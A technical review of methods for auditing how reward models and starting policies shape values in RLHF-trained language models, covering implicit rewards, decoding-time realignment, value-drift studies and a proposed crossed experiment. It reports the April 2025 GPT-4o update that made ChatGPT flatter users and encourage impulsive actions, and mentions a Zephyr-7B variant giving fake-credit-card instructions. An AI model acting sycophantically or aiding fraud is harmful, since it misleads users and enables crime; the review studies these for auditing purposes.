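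The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy can be badly wrong for one-word answers. If a policy says "freedom" half the time and "love" half the time, always picking "freedom" gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Best-of-n sampling can't exceed that, but the formula keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the original policy's probability of giving the answer that best-of-n sampling picked. When n draws would almost certainly include that answer, the estimate is close to log(1/ε), and when ε is tiny, it matches the usual formula. They conjecture that on average the estimate never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical examples, but they have not proved it.

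Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised training can change a trait in opposite directions, even at the same distance from the reference policy. With the ten answers from the flattery example, picking the best of four raises the share of flattering answers from 40 to 50 percent, at a divergence of 0.59 nats. Ideal training with a β of 1 moves the policy almost as far, 0.58 nats, but lowers the share to 29 percent. The results differ because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while training makes the top answer more likely the further it is ahead of the next, here by 1.5 points.

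Best-of-n sampling also can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n. If the reference policy gives an answer once in ten million times, best-of-n sampling with n at 16 gives it less than once in 600,000 times, however high its score. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy would take about 60,000 draws for every answer kept. The method is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a short or heavily penalised training run, but a poor one for a run that moves the policy far from the reference. It also keeps sampling from the same policy, whereas PPO samples from one that changes during training. *RewardBench 2* found reward models that were good at selecting answers but gave poor results when used for training.

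Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n sampling achieved a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning did, but that doesn't make it a better guide to what training does. No policy can have a higher average score than the KL-regularised optimum at the same divergence, so a reinforcement learning run with a lower average score than best-of-n sampling at the same divergence has fallen short of that optimum. Best-of-n sampling has a natural advantage on win rate, because both depend only on which response scores higher, not by how much.

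### Changing β at decoding time

If the trained policy is available, an auditor can ask how a trait would have changed under a stronger or weaker penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to do this without the reward model. Suppose the developer trained with a penalty weight of β. The optimal policy for a weight of β/λ is then

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_trained(y|x)^λ

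When λ is 0, this is the reference policy, and when λ is 1, it is the trained policy. A λ of 2 corresponds to half the original β. For example, suppose the only possible answers are "freedom" and "love", and the reference policy produces "freedom" 10 percent of the time and the trained policy 23 percent. A λ of 4 then gives 86 percent, which matches the earlier formula's result for a one-point reward gap and a β of 0.25.

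For long answers, the sum over all possible answers is too large to compute. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two models one token at a time. At each step, they add λ times the trained policy's logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities) to (1 − λ) times the reference policy's, convert the result into probabilities and sample the next token.

Token-by-token mixing only approximates a change in β. Suppose the reference policy begins half its answers with "I value" and half with "It depends", and after "I value" it writes "freedom" or "love" equally often. The trained policy differs only in writing "freedom" 99 percent of the time after "I value". Exactly halving β would raise the share of answers that begin with "I value" to 66 percent, because it would make "I value freedom" much more likely. Token-by-token mixing would leave the share at 50 percent, because both policies begin with "I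 value" half the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation against models that they retrained with different values of β. In a small experiment, the reward depended only on whether a summary had the right length. The mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards, and their summaries had similar length distributions. In a second experiment, they trained a summarisation model with a β of 0.1 and used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used a larger language model, PaLM 2, to judge summaries of 1,000 test posts. The mixed models' win rates were generally close to those of the retrained models, even at the lower values of β, where the method extrapolates beyond the trained policy. Both kinds of model also improved when β fell below 0.1, so the original penalty was probably too strong.

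This is good evidence that the method predicts length and overall quality. Liu and colleagues did not measure traits such as flattery or stated values, but they give one example from safety training. They asked Zephyr-7B, a public chatbot, how to make a fake credit card. With a λ of 0, the answer gave instructions. With a λ of 1/6, it disapproved but offered a general overview, and with a λ of 1, it warned against the idea. With a λ of 10, it still refused, but words started to run together. When they asked another model to rewrite a list of arguments, a λ of 5 made it copy them word for word and add meaningless text.

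An auditor can use such a series to plot a trait's frequency against λ. If naming freedom is about as common at 0 as at 1, the leaning was already in the reference policy. If its frequency climbs steadily with λ, training favoured it. Sampling this way takes about twice the time and memory, because both models have to run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training one model to imitate the mixture, which avoids the extra time and memory but requires a new training run.

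Treating λ as a change in β assumes that the trained policy is the optimum for the β its developer used. If training stopped early or introduced odd behaviors, mixing exaggerates the change that took place, which may differ from what more training on the same reward would produce. The choice of reference model also matters. Liu and colleagues suggest using the public base and instruction-tuned versions of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Those versions also differ by supervised fine-tuning, so mixing them would vary the effect of all post-training, not just the effect of the reward.

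### Reading the implicit reward

An auditor can use the same two models to compute the implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), for any answer. An auditor who also has the reward model can compare its scores with the implicit reward. With ideal training, plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward model's score for answers to one prompt gives a straight line with a slope of 1/β. A flatter line suggests that training stopped short of the optimum. Points far from the line are answers that training favoured more or less than their scores would justify, and a researcher who studied only the reward model would wrongly predict how training affected them.

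The readout is least reliable for rare answers. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined for an answer with zero probability under the reference policy and poorly calibrated when that probability is small. A search over a whole vocabulary therefore returns junk tokens, which is why the follow-up to the token search weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability.

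Implicit reward models can also be sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same preference data and loss, and compared how accurately they ranked new answers. The implicit reward models usually did worse than the ordinary ones when the team paraphrased or translated the answers, but they did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code.

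Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of model learns. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may therefore leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An auditor who finds that training favoured "freedom" can't assume that it also favoured "liberty", and should test several wordings of each value.

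The implicit reward can also clearly favor answers that the policy can't write. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to distinguish routes that are Hamiltonian cycles (they visit every point in a network once and return to the start) from routes that aren't. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model, but the language model produced no correct cycles.

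They prove that, in general, an implicit reward can put every correct answer δ points above every incorrect one even if training multiplied the total probability of correct answers by no more than exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, that factor is 148. A model that originally solved a problem once in a billion attempts would then solve it at most about once in seven million, even though its implicit reward ranks the answers perfectly. The implicit reward measures the change in an answer's log-probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be very rare.

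Both results concern models trained on fixed pairs of answers, as in DPO. A policy trained with PPO learns from its own answers, and its implicit reward may behave differently. With either method, the readout is most informative for answers that the policy gives fairly often.

### Looking for the reward in activations

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) looked for traces of the reward in the trained model's activations instead of its output probabilities. The team used PPO to train three small language models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), so the team knew the exact reward for each word.

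They used sparse autoencoders to break activations from the five feed-forward layers that training had changed most into features. They then built sets of sentences that were identical except for one word, which was positive, neutral or negative. They used the distance between the activations for a neutral word and those for a positive or negative one as their estimate of the learned reward, and trained a probe to predict it from the features.

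The probe's predictions barely correlated with the true word ratings. Kendall's τ was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three models, and only the 0.09 was statistically significant. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although its true rating was 2.7. Marks and colleagues also report that the probes gave positive and negative words the correct sign between 76 and 92 percent of the time. With accuracy that high, τ would normally be much higher, unless the two tests used different words or nearly all the words in one of them had the same sign.

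Predictions were more accurate for words that the trained model used often. This fits how policy training works, since a model learns little about the reward for words it rarely writes.

A second experiment gave much better results, but they are harder to interpret. The team used DPO to train four models to be helpful and harmless, and separately to be toxic. Probes then predicted whether the training would have favoured a text, with at least 99.8 percent accuracy in every case. But the labels came from how the team had constructed the texts, and the two tasks used opposite labels, so a probe that only detected toxic language could do equally well on both. Language models probably represent toxicity before any preference training, so the natural control would be to run the same probe on the starting model. The reported baseline for the film reviews was a regression with random weights, which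 can't rule out this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that the features matter to the trained model. When Marks and colleagues switched off features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the film-review task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but didn't change in the third. These effects are small, and the method tests what training favoured less directly than the log-ratio of two models does.

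### Reading next-token probabilities

Christian and colleagues compared reward scores with the next-token probabilities of ten Gemma models. "The" was the most likely token in four of the five base models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked high in the base models, but not in the instruction-tuned models or the reward models.

Tokens like "The" are a problem mainly because these lists show each model's overall tendencies, which include its grammar. Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from another removes much of what they share. When Christian and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities for "the worst thing ever" from those for "the best thing ever", the newer and larger models produced something close to the contrast between "Love" and "Despair" they had seen in reward models. Subtracting the starting model's log-probabilities from the trained policy's, on the same prompt,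 would test more directly what training changed.

The Gemma models don't allow a clean version of that test. The study had base and instruction-tuned versions, so comparing them would mix the effects of supervised fine-tuning with those of all later training. The team also formatted the prompts differently for the two versions, and the models were not trained using the ten reward models in the audit. The results therefore can't show how well those reward models predict a policy's answers.

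### Which open models allow a full comparison

To compare an actual reward with an implicit one, an auditor needs the reward model, the starting model and the trained policy from the same training run. The leading labs' reward models were still private in 2026, and the public sets that include all three come from smaller and older models.

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the starting model, several reward models and the trained policies for its Tülu 2.5 family. This contradicts Christian and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model. The institute started from Tülu 2 13B and used the reward models to train the policies with PPO. Peking University's Beaver family also includes a supervised fine-tuned model, a reward model and a trained policy. Beaver's training used a second model to score harmfulness,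 so its reward model alone doesn't give the full reward.

Other releases are useful for some of the tests. Zephyr-7B has a public SFT model and a public policy trained from it with a β of 0.1. Together these are enough for decoding-time realignment and for computing the implicit reward. But its developers used DPO, so there is no separate reward model to compare. The Allen Institute's later Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families do include reward models, but the institute trained the policies with DPO and on tasks with checkable answers, rather than on the reward models' scores.

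Researchers at Princeton have already trained a public language model using ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues audited. They used ArmoRM to score answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trained that model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. An auditor could ask the original and trained models to name the greatest thing ever and check whether the change in their answers follows ArmoRM's ranking. The training did not directly use the size of the gaps between ArmoRM's scores, so this test can check only the order of the scores.

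## Tests that train policies and change one part at a time

Comparing released models shows what one training run did, but not what the same policy would have learned from a different reward model. To find that out, researchers have to train policies themselves, changing only one part of the pipeline at a time. Few have done this with values, and in those studies it is often hard to tell how much of the result comes from the reward model.

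### Planting a known preference

If researchers put a preference into a reward model themselves, they know what to look for in the policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses this approach to catch companies that train on customers' documents after promising not to. An auditor uploads a document containing a random marker and asks a question about the document, with an instruction to insert an odd string, such as eleven capital letters, if the marker is present. The auditor then gives slightly better ratings to answers that contain the string. If the company trains on the documents, its reward model should learn to prefer the string whenever the marker is present.

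The team trained 100 policies on each of two datasets, half of them with the documents included. One percent of the training examples contained the marker. In the reward models that had seen the documents, the marker raised the score of an answer with the string by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on the other. In the trained policies, it raised the string's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12 nats. Chen and colleagues divide the log-probability increases by the score increases and conclude that about 17 to 23 percent of the reward model's preference reached the policy.

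That ratio divides nats by reward points, so it depends on the reward model's scale. If the team had multiplied every score and β by ten, the optimal policy would have been the same but the ratio ten times smaller. At the KL-regularised optimum, a reward gap of Δr between two answers shifts their log-odds by Δr/β. The paper's appendix gives a β of 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. With ordinary KL-regularised training, a gap of 0.48 points should shift the log-odds by 48 nats under PPO and 12 under GRPO. The observed shift of 0.08 nats is less than 1 percent of either.

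Even this comparison is rough, because the team compared the same string under two different documents, and each document is a different prompt. Write x₁ for the prompt with the marker, x₀ for the prompt without it, and y for an answer that contains the string. At the optimum,

log π*(y|x₁) − log π*(y|x₀) = [ log π_ref(y|x₁) − log π_ref(y|x₀) ] + Δr/β − [ log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₀) ]

The last bracket can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer a probability of one in a million with either document. Its log-probability can then rise by at most 13.8 nats, because no probability exceeds 1. If Δr/β is 48, Z(x₁) cancels the other 34 nats.

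A better test would keep the marked document fixed and compare an answer that contains the string with the same answer without it. If Δr is the gap between their scores and ΔL is the change in their log-odds during training, then β·ΔL/Δr is 0 when training had no effect and 1 at the optimum. This ratio has no units and doesn't involve Z.

The planted preference was clear in the reward model but barely visible in the policy. The marker made the string about 8 to 13 percent more likely, which hardly matters for a string the policy almost never writes. Chen and colleagues say the small effect is consistent with the KL penalty, but such low values of β would have allowed a far larger shift. Training more likely stopped well short of the optimum. The reward model can reward the string only after the policy writes it, and the team needed a strongly worded instruction to get the policy to write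 it often enough. When only 0.1 percent of examples contained the marker, the effect nearly vanished.

The result was about the same for policies built on Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, two small language models from different developers. The starting model may still matter for values, because language models differ a lot in how readily they name freedom or love, whereas neither of these two would be expected to favour a random string.

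### Following values through the stages of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's stated values change during training. The team selected 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, from the PRISM dataset that Elle also used. At many points during training, they had the model answer each question five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged its judgements. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time.

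The experiments started with base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model, barely changed the neutral share and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models largely copied the stances in their training data, where 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

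Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model. Only PPO used an explicit reward model. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning. The changes were small on many topics, but this conclusion is a little too strong, because with UltraFeedback the share of answers supporting climate action rose by 20 percentage points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

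This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style, so a reward model can't learn much about values from them. If a reward model trained on them still has a clear leaning on immigration, that leaning may well come from its base model or from a feature of style that correlates with the stance.

To test this explanation, the team created preference data in which the answers differed sharply in values. For 9,453 prompts, a larger model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The team labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table averages the paper's results over the 11 topics to show how much the favoured stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

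| Method | WildChat start, trained to support | WildChat start, trained to oppose | Alpaca start, trained to support | Alpaca start, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | +5 | +5 | +36 |
| DPO | +42 | +49 | +11 | +27 |
| SimPO | +17 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in supervised fine-tuning, and attribute this to its KL penalty. Their conclusion fits the model trained on WildChat, but with the same β of 0.05, PPO made the model trained on Alpaca far more likely to oppose the positions in question. The difference may come from what each policy writes. The WildChat model gives mostly neutral answers, so PPO seldom gets an opposing answer to reinforce, whereas the Alpaca model takes sides more often.

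The same preference data can therefore have a large effect on one starting policy and almost none on another, which an audit of the reward model alone would not reveal. However, the paper doesn't specify which language model the reward models were built from. It also prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen on Alpaca, almost certainly by mistake, so the Alpaca figures may belong to Qwen. The contrast between starting policies holds even if they do, because using PPO to train Qwen to oppose raised its opposition by only about 1 point from the WildChat start.

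The comparison between methods is weaker. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so DPO may have moved the WildChat model further because it took larger steps. The best learning rate differs between methods, but the paper doesn't compare the policies at equal KL divergence from their starting point, which would have helped separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of training. The DPO runs also moved less with a smaller β, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. This too suggests that training stopped before reaching the optimum, since β also multiplies the DPO gradient.

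Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model more directly in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. Each model first had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then one pass of preference training.

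They measured values with a task from research on politeness. A friend has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model must choose what to tell them from eight options such as "amazing" and "not amazing". They used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to being informative, to making the friend feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, with both datasets and both training methods. Training on UltraFeedback made both models more informative, and training on HH-RLHF made both kinder, but neither dataset made the two models converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model may matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

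All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the study shows that policies trained on one reward model can keep different values, but not how much a different reward model would have changed them. PPO did bring the models together on one measure, the balance between informativeness and kindness that a speaker wants to project. On a scale where 1 is entirely informative, this balance ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs. Under DPO, it stayed close to 1 for Qwen and was lower for Llama. The shared reward model may have caused the convergence under PPO, but with more than one pass of training, the models might have separated again or moved closer on the other measures.

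In 2026, Josh Engels and three colleagues reported a related result for much larger models in Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on a programming task, and on a sample of 50,000 real user prompts. The team warns against assuming that this applies to other model families.

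This is the best evidence so far that the result isn't limited to small models. But reward models could still have a large influence on values, because supervised fine-tuning data often come from models that developers have already trained with RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality largely to refusals by GPT-3.5, the chatbot that wrote the answers. A reward model used to train GPT-3.5 could have shaped those refusals, which a new model would then learn to imitate. An auditor who studied only the new model's own reward model would miss this influence.

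It is also unclear which fine-tuning examples produce a given trait. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers often test small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model. This update included changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

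One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

The covariance formula shows how changes that look safe can combine badly. Light training makes a trait more common if the trait's covariance with the total reward is positive. When the total is a weighted sum of rewards, that covariance is the weighted sum of the trait's covariances with each reward. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.05 with the primary reward and +0.08 with user ratings. If each reward has a weight of 1, the total covariance is +0.03, so light training makes sycophancy more common.

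| Weight of primary reward | Weight of user ratings | Covariance of sycophancy with total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.035 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.005 |

With either change alone, training still discourages sycophancy, but with both, it makes sycophancy slightly more common. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor its rewards. The example shows that an auditor could correctly find that the primary reward model penalises sycophancy and still be wrong about the chatbot.

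OpenAI's evaluations of the finished model missed the problem too. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. So testing the trained policy isn't enough if nobody measures the relevant trait.

OpenAI's post gives the company's early assessment of what happened and doesn't report a controlled experiment. OpenAI could have measured how much each change contributed by training versions of GPT-4o with one change removed at a time.

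### Crossing reward models with starting policies

To separate the reward model's influence from the starting model's, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. They could take one reward model built on Llama and one built on Gemma, and use each to train both a Llama and a Gemma starting policy. With three values of β and three random seeds for every combination, this makes 36 training runs.

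Much of the material for these tests already exists. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical preference data, and the models are public, including versions from different points in training. Llama and Gemma divide text into different tokens, which makes it harder to train a policy from one family with a reward model from the other. *RewardBench 2* used only reward models with the policy's own tokenizer in its PPO experiments, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Mixing them is still possible, because the reward model can score the policy's finished answer as ordinary text.

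Both starting policies should have supervised fine-tuning on the same data, or the comparison would mix the effects of the base model and the fine-tuning data. But *Value Drifts* suggests that shared fine-tuning could remove much of the difference between the policies, so researchers should measure both policies' leanings just before reinforcement learning begins. If the leanings are nearly the same, fine-tuning two copies of one base model, one on WildChat and the other on Alpaca, may give a better contrast.

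The two reward models' scores also need a common scale. The team could pool answers from both starting policies, calculate the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores on them, and use those same values to normalize that model's scores throughout training.

Two controls would show how much policies change for reasons unrelated to the reward model's preferences. In one, every answer gets the same score, so the starting policy is already optimal, and any change in its values must come from the training procedure. In the other, the researchers shuffle the real scores among the answers to each prompt, so the updates are about as large as in a normal run but carry no information about which answers are better. If a policy still drifts towards naming love, the reward model's preference for love can't be the cause. Running both controls on both starting policies, with three seeds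 each and one value of β, would add 12 runs.

The team should compare policies at the same β and also at the same KL divergence from their starting points. Runs with the same β may end at very different KL divergences, and a policy that has moved 8 nats will probably show more of the reward model's influence than one that has moved 2. If the team saves each policy often during training, it can find a pair with nearly equal divergences.

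Matching by KL alone would also mislead, because ideal policies with the same β can end at different KL distances from their starting points. If "freedom" scores one point above "love" and β is 1, a policy that starts at 10 percent "freedom" ends 0.07 nats from its start, while one that starts at 50 percent ends 0.11 nats away. Comparing policies at equal β tests the formula, and comparing them at equal KL shows whether their values differ only because one moved further. The team should measure KL on the questions about values as well as on the training prompts, since most of a policy's KL could come from changes in formatting.

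### When the two influences should simply add

For two complete answers to the same prompt, the formula makes a simple prediction. If L is the log-odds of y₁ over y₂, then at the optimum

L(after training) = L(starting policy) + ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) / β

The starting policy and the reward model each contribute one term, and neither term depends on the other. Suppose one starting policy answers "freedom" 95 percent of the time and "love" otherwise, while the other gives each answer half the time. One reward model scores "freedom" a point higher, and the other scores "love" a point higher. With a β of 1, ideal training gives these shares of "freedom", with the log-odds in brackets:

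| Starting policy | Reward model favours "freedom" | Reward model favours "love" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% "freedom" (3) | 98% (4) | 88% (2) | 10 points (2 nats) |
| 50% "freedom" (0) | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) | 46 points (2 nats) |

The choice of reward model has the same effect on both policies only when the effect is measured in log-odds. Researchers should therefore use log-odds to test for an interaction, that is, whether the reward model's effect depends on the starting policy. They can calculate the log-odds from the models' probabilities for the two answers, without sampling.

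If the two differences in log-odds are clearly unequal, at least one policy hasn't reached its optimum. The policy that starts at 95 percent rarely writes "love", so it learns slowly about the gap between the answers. If training stops early, its difference might be 1 nat when the other policy's is close to 2. Equal differences don't show that the policies have reached their optima, because all four could fall short by the same fraction. The experiment therefore needs several values of β to check that the shift is proportional to 1/β.

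If a Llama-based policy and a Llama-based reward model both favour "freedom", their contributions add up, and this combination names freedom most often. The formula predicts this double effect of a shared base model without any interaction.

The simple sum fails for whole categories of answers, such as all the answers that name freedom. For two categories A and B, the log-odds after ideal training are

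log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + log( E_ref[exp(r/β) | A] / E_ref[exp(r/β) | B] )

Here E_ref[exp(r/β) | A] is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers in category A. That average depends on how often the reference policy writes each of those answers, so the second term now depends on both the reward model and the reference policy.

Suppose the answers that name freedom are either one word or a paragraph. A reward model gives 2 points to those paragraphs and 0 to everything else, and β is 1. If a policy writes paragraphs in 10 percent of its answers that name freedom, ideal training raises the log-odds of naming freedom rather than love by 0.49 nats. For a policy that writes them in 90 percent, the rise is 1.91 nats. A second reward model that scores everything equally would change neither policy. The effect of switching reward models differs between the two policies by 1.42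 nats, even though training is ideal for both.

For categories, researchers should first predict the interaction by reweighting samples from each starting policy, then compare the result with that prediction. Before training, they should also choose fixed pairs of answers, with several wordings of each value, to test directly whether the policies reached their optima.

### The closest experiments so far

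No published study appears to have run this full design with values as the outcome, but three have run large parts of it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used several reward models to train four policies from the InternLM, Llama and Qwen families with PPO. This shows that crossing reward models with policies from different developers is practical, but the team measured the policies' performance on 20 ability tests, not their values.

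Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, came closest to this kind of test on the reward side. They changed how strongly a reward model scores four features of an answer: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. For each feature, they made about 600 pairs of answers, identical except that one lacked the feature, and shifted the training labels for those pairs. They combined these changes in different ways to make eight edited reward models. They trained a ninth, the placebo, on the same pairs with labels that kept the original preferences.

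They used all nine to continue training each of six policies, for 54 runs of 200 steps each, and fixed their predictions before the runs began. One prediction used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, measured on the current policy's own answers. The other combined how often the features occur together with the average drop in score when they deleted a feature and left everything else unchanged, as in a matched-pair audit.

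After 200 steps, the covariance explained 82 percent of the variation in how the policies' headers, lists and length had changed relative to the placebo, while the prediction based on deletions explained 50 percent. These figures exclude two of the eight edited reward models, which had made answers grow until many reached the length limit. Across the six policies, the two methods agreed on the direction of 20 changes, and they were right about all 20. The covariance did better mainly because it also predicted the effect on length, which the researchers hadn't edited directly.

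This is the strongest experimental evidence that auditors should measure a reward model on the policy's own answers. The 82 percent measures only how well the pattern of changes fits, because the team estimated the overall size of the effect from the same runs. In a harder test, they kept that estimate fixed and predicted the results of three real upgrades to the reward model. Those predictions explained 66 percent of the variation.

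The deletions also showed that adding up matched-pair results can be misleading. Removing headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all of them lowered it by 0.49. An auditor who tested the features separately would have badly underestimated how much formatting as a whole raised the score.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which edits would reduce the gap between the reward model's score and the scores of two stronger reward models. The covariance ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. The covariance described the policy before the change, and the policy kept changing afterward, so an auditor would need to measure it again during a long run.

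Their results for β matter for anyone planning the crossed experiment. At first, policies moved at the same speed whatever β was. Later they levelled off at about half the distance that 1/β would imply, as if training included an extra penalty of roughly 0.003 to 0.007 on top of the chosen β. The extra penalty comes from a single experiment, so its size is uncertain. The early result follows from a simple model in which the shift after t steps is proportional to

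(1 − exp(−ηβt)) / β

where η sets the speed of learning. When ηβt is small, this is close to ηt, and β drops out. If a run stops when ηβt is 0.1, doubling β reduces the shift by only about 5 percent, although it would halve the shift at the end of training. Researchers who compare three values of β after a short run may wrongly conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

All six policies came from the same small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and differed only in the random seeds of their earlier training, so the experiment provides little evidence about starting policies with contrasting values. Formatting is also easier to measure than values, because a simple program can count headers.

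*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also kept the starting model fixed but used many more rewards. It tested whether combining policies already trained on other rewards can predict the result of training on a new one. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and all the policies are at the exact optimum, the new policy's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is the same weighted sum of the old policies' log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. Compared with policies actually trained on such combined rewards, the predictions recovered most of the gain in reward, and their errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs on the same reward.

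That second run also provides a baseline for the crossed experiment. If policies trained on the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models differ from each other no more than two runs with the same reward model do, the study has not detected an effect of the reward model.

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained 20 policies on 20 simple rewards, such as formality and variety of vocabulary. The policies' log-ratios varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Different rewards evidently had overlapping effects on this model, so if an auditor finds many differences between two reward models, they may not all appear in the policies. But most of the study's language policies were trained from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be able to reflect more of the distinctions between rewards.

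### Cost, noise and model size

According to Wang and colleagues, a reinforcement learning run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. If each run takes 200 GPU-hours and a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the crossed experiment's 36 main runs and 12 controls would cost about $29,000. Runs long enough to show the effect of β could cost more. A university group could probably afford the experiment at this scale, but repeating it with a 70-billion-parameter policy would be far more expensive.

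Three seeds may be too few to detect an interaction. Suppose the log-odds of "freedom" over "love" have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across runs that differ only in their seed. At one value of β, the average effect of switching reward models has a standard error of 0.29 nats, so the 2-nat effect in the worked example would be obvious. The interaction is the difference between the two effects being averaged, and its standard error is 0.58 nats. An interaction of 1 nat, caused by one policy getting only halfway to its optimum, could easily be mistaken for noise.

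Real variation could be larger. In *Behavioral Canaries*, a test that allowed 10 percent false alarms failed to distinguish at least a third of the policies trained on the marked documents from policies that had never seen them. Those runs differed in their data as well as their seeds. Wang and colleagues reduced the noise by using the same seed and prompt order for all nine runs that started from the same policy, then subtracting the placebo run's results. The crossed experiment could use the same method, at least among runs that share a starting policy.

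Another problem is that the design has only one reward model from each family, which more policy training seeds wouldn't solve. If the two differ, the cause could be chance variation in how those reward models turned out rather than the choice of Llama or Gemma. Training three reward models on each base model, and using a different one with each policy seed, would address this without adding policy runs. It would also increase the variation within each combination, making small effects harder to detect.

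Results from models with 2 or 3 billion parameters may not carry over to leading chatbots. The contrast between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size in the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, so a small experiment could understate the starting model's influence. Larger policies might also learn faster from the same reward, in which case a small experiment could overstate that influence. The Gemini comparison involved models of the relevant size, but it removed all of the reinforcement learning at once, so it can't isolate the reward model's effect. A developer could come much closer to isolating it by training one production-sized policy twice in its own pipeline, changing only the reward model.
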